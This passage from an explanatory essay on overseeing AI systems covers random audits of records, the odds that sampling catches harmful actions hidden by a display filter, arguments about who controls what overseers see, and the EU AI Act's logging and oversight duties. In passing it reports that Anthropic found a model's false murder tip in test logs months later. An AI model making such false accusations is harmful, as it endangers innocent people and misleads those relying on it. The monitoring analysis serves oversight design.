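The principal can make the promise binding by giving up control of the records. An outside body could hold them and release only those picked in a random draw. The draw should take place after the work, so that the technician can't prepare for it, and should use a source that neither side controls, such as a public lottery. A fixed delay also works if the outside body enforces it and it lasts until the consequences of the work are known.

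Most organisations would want an exception for failures, but in Prat's example this exception would bring back the problem. Suppose the principal looks at the repair only when the machine still doesn't work. A technician whose tests point to the software then expects these beliefs about their ability:

software repair: 2/3 × 3/5 + 1/3 × 0 = 0.40

hardware repair: 1/3 × 3/5 + 2/3 × 1/2 ≈ 0.53

The technician again repairs the hardware, because a failed software repair looks so bad. The same calculation shows that the technician does honest work only if the principal examines no more than two in five failures, chosen at random. Alternatively, investigators could examine every failure but not tell whoever decides on careers what they learn about individuals. International rules for aviation accidents come close to this, since under them investigators should aim to prevent accidents and not to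 assign blame.

Random checks are good at catching repeated misconduct. If the principal checks two jobs in seven, a worker who breaks the rules on ten jobs has a 97% chance of being checked on at least one of them. But random checks at that rate catch a single offence only 29% of the time, so an organisation should always check actions that could do irreversible harm, even if this makes people more cautious. For AI models, the promise about training is the useful one.

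### Who decides what to withhold?

All this gives a lot of power to whoever chooses what overseers see. A manager can call a display "simplified" when it leaves out the department's mistakes, and a developer can say a test must stay secret because models would learn to pass it. Either might be right, but both also benefit from withholding the information.

Some legal scholars argue that companies and public bodies have much less reason to keep their decision systems secret than they usually claim. The usual reasons are that people would game a system they understood and that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. But those who build and run such systems are agents of the public, and may use these reasons to hide careless or self-serving choices. Disclosure helps expose such choices, so it may be justified even when the worries about gaming or trade secrets are real.

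On this view, the pattern of a system's errors can be a reason for suspicion. A lender loses money on a bad loan, but most of the harm from wrongly rejecting an applicant falls on the applicant. If the system rejects many good applicants to avoid a few bad loans, the lender may be putting its own interests first. The scholars propose that strongly lopsided errors, or large differences between social groups, should create a presumption in favour of disclosure that the company would have to rebut. They add that disclosure can be partial, delayed or limited to certain audiences. Even when a company has a good reason for secrecy, it can usually reveal the general nature of its training data and the main features of the system's design.

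This argument is about secrecy towards the public, but it also shows why the person who filters the information shouldn't be the only one who can see the rest. It doesn't follow that every reviewer should see every log. An organisation can record everything, show reviewers a selection, and let independent investigators open the full record. Hodoscope does something similar on a small scale, because a reviewer can click any point on the map to read the original action.

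Unread records can be useful long after the event. Anthropic found its model's false murder tip in test logs 72 days later, and could not have done so if it had saved only what someone was reading at the time. But full records cost money to store and protect, and may contain private information.

Regular checks of the hidden material can reveal a bad filter. If 2% of the actions a filter hides are harmful, a random sample of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one of them. But if only one hidden action in 10,000 is harmful, the chance is about 1%. Sampling can therefore show that a filter fails often, but it can't rule out a rare disaster.

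### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act treats recording and display separately. It distinguishes providers, who develop AI systems, from deployers, who use them in their work. The table lists the main duties for high-risk systems in the text adopted in 2024.

| Article | Main duty |
|---|---|
| 12 | Providers must build systems that automatically record events. |
| 13 | Providers must make systems clear enough for deployers to interpret the output, and explain the oversight measures and how to collect and interpret logs. |
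| 14 | Providers must design systems so that overseers can understand their limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. |
| 26 | Deployers must give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the system, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. |

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as education and the administration of justice, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, the changes keep the Act's core requirements.

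Many systems will stay exempt from the duties for longer. If a high-risk system was on the market before the relevant date, the amended Act covers it only if its design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The European Commission can also limit how Articles 12 to 14 apply to some products where other EU law gives equal protection, but this power doesn't cover deployers' duties under Article 26.

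Selective display appears to be lawful. Article 12 covers what a system must be able to record, and Article 14 covers what an overseer must be able to do, but neither requires the overseer to see everything in the record. Article 14 requires appropriate and proportionate measures, so a provider could argue that a short, well-sorted list supports oversight better than a complete one. A display that hid the signs of a malfunction would be hard to defend. No court has had to decide what a display may leave out, since the duties don't yet apply.

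The other remedies fit the Act to different degrees. Asking reviewers for their own judgement first is one way to address automation bias, which Article 14 names. The article doesn't mention automation neglect, the mistake the radiologists made. Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve every output, so unless another law forbade it, the AI could decide some cases alone if somebody monitored it and could step in. A deployer who promised never to look at how the system works would probably breach the duty to monitor it. Random checks should be easier to reconcile with that duty.

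The Act goes further for one use, remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it, which is close to requiring independent votes. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

The six-month minimum for logs may be too short. In August 2026, Anthropic found records of a serious incident from January. A company that kept its logs for exactly six months would have deleted those records by then.

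Providers also have little official guidance on what good oversight looks like in practice. Companies that follow the EU's harmonised standards are presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. But only one such standard for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, since updated). That standard covers quality management.

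The Act may matter less for AI agents than for scan-reading software. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk. They also consider the Act's approach to oversight poorly suited to systems meant to work mostly autonomously. If a coding agent isn't high-risk, these four articles don't require its provider to keep logs or its user to read them.
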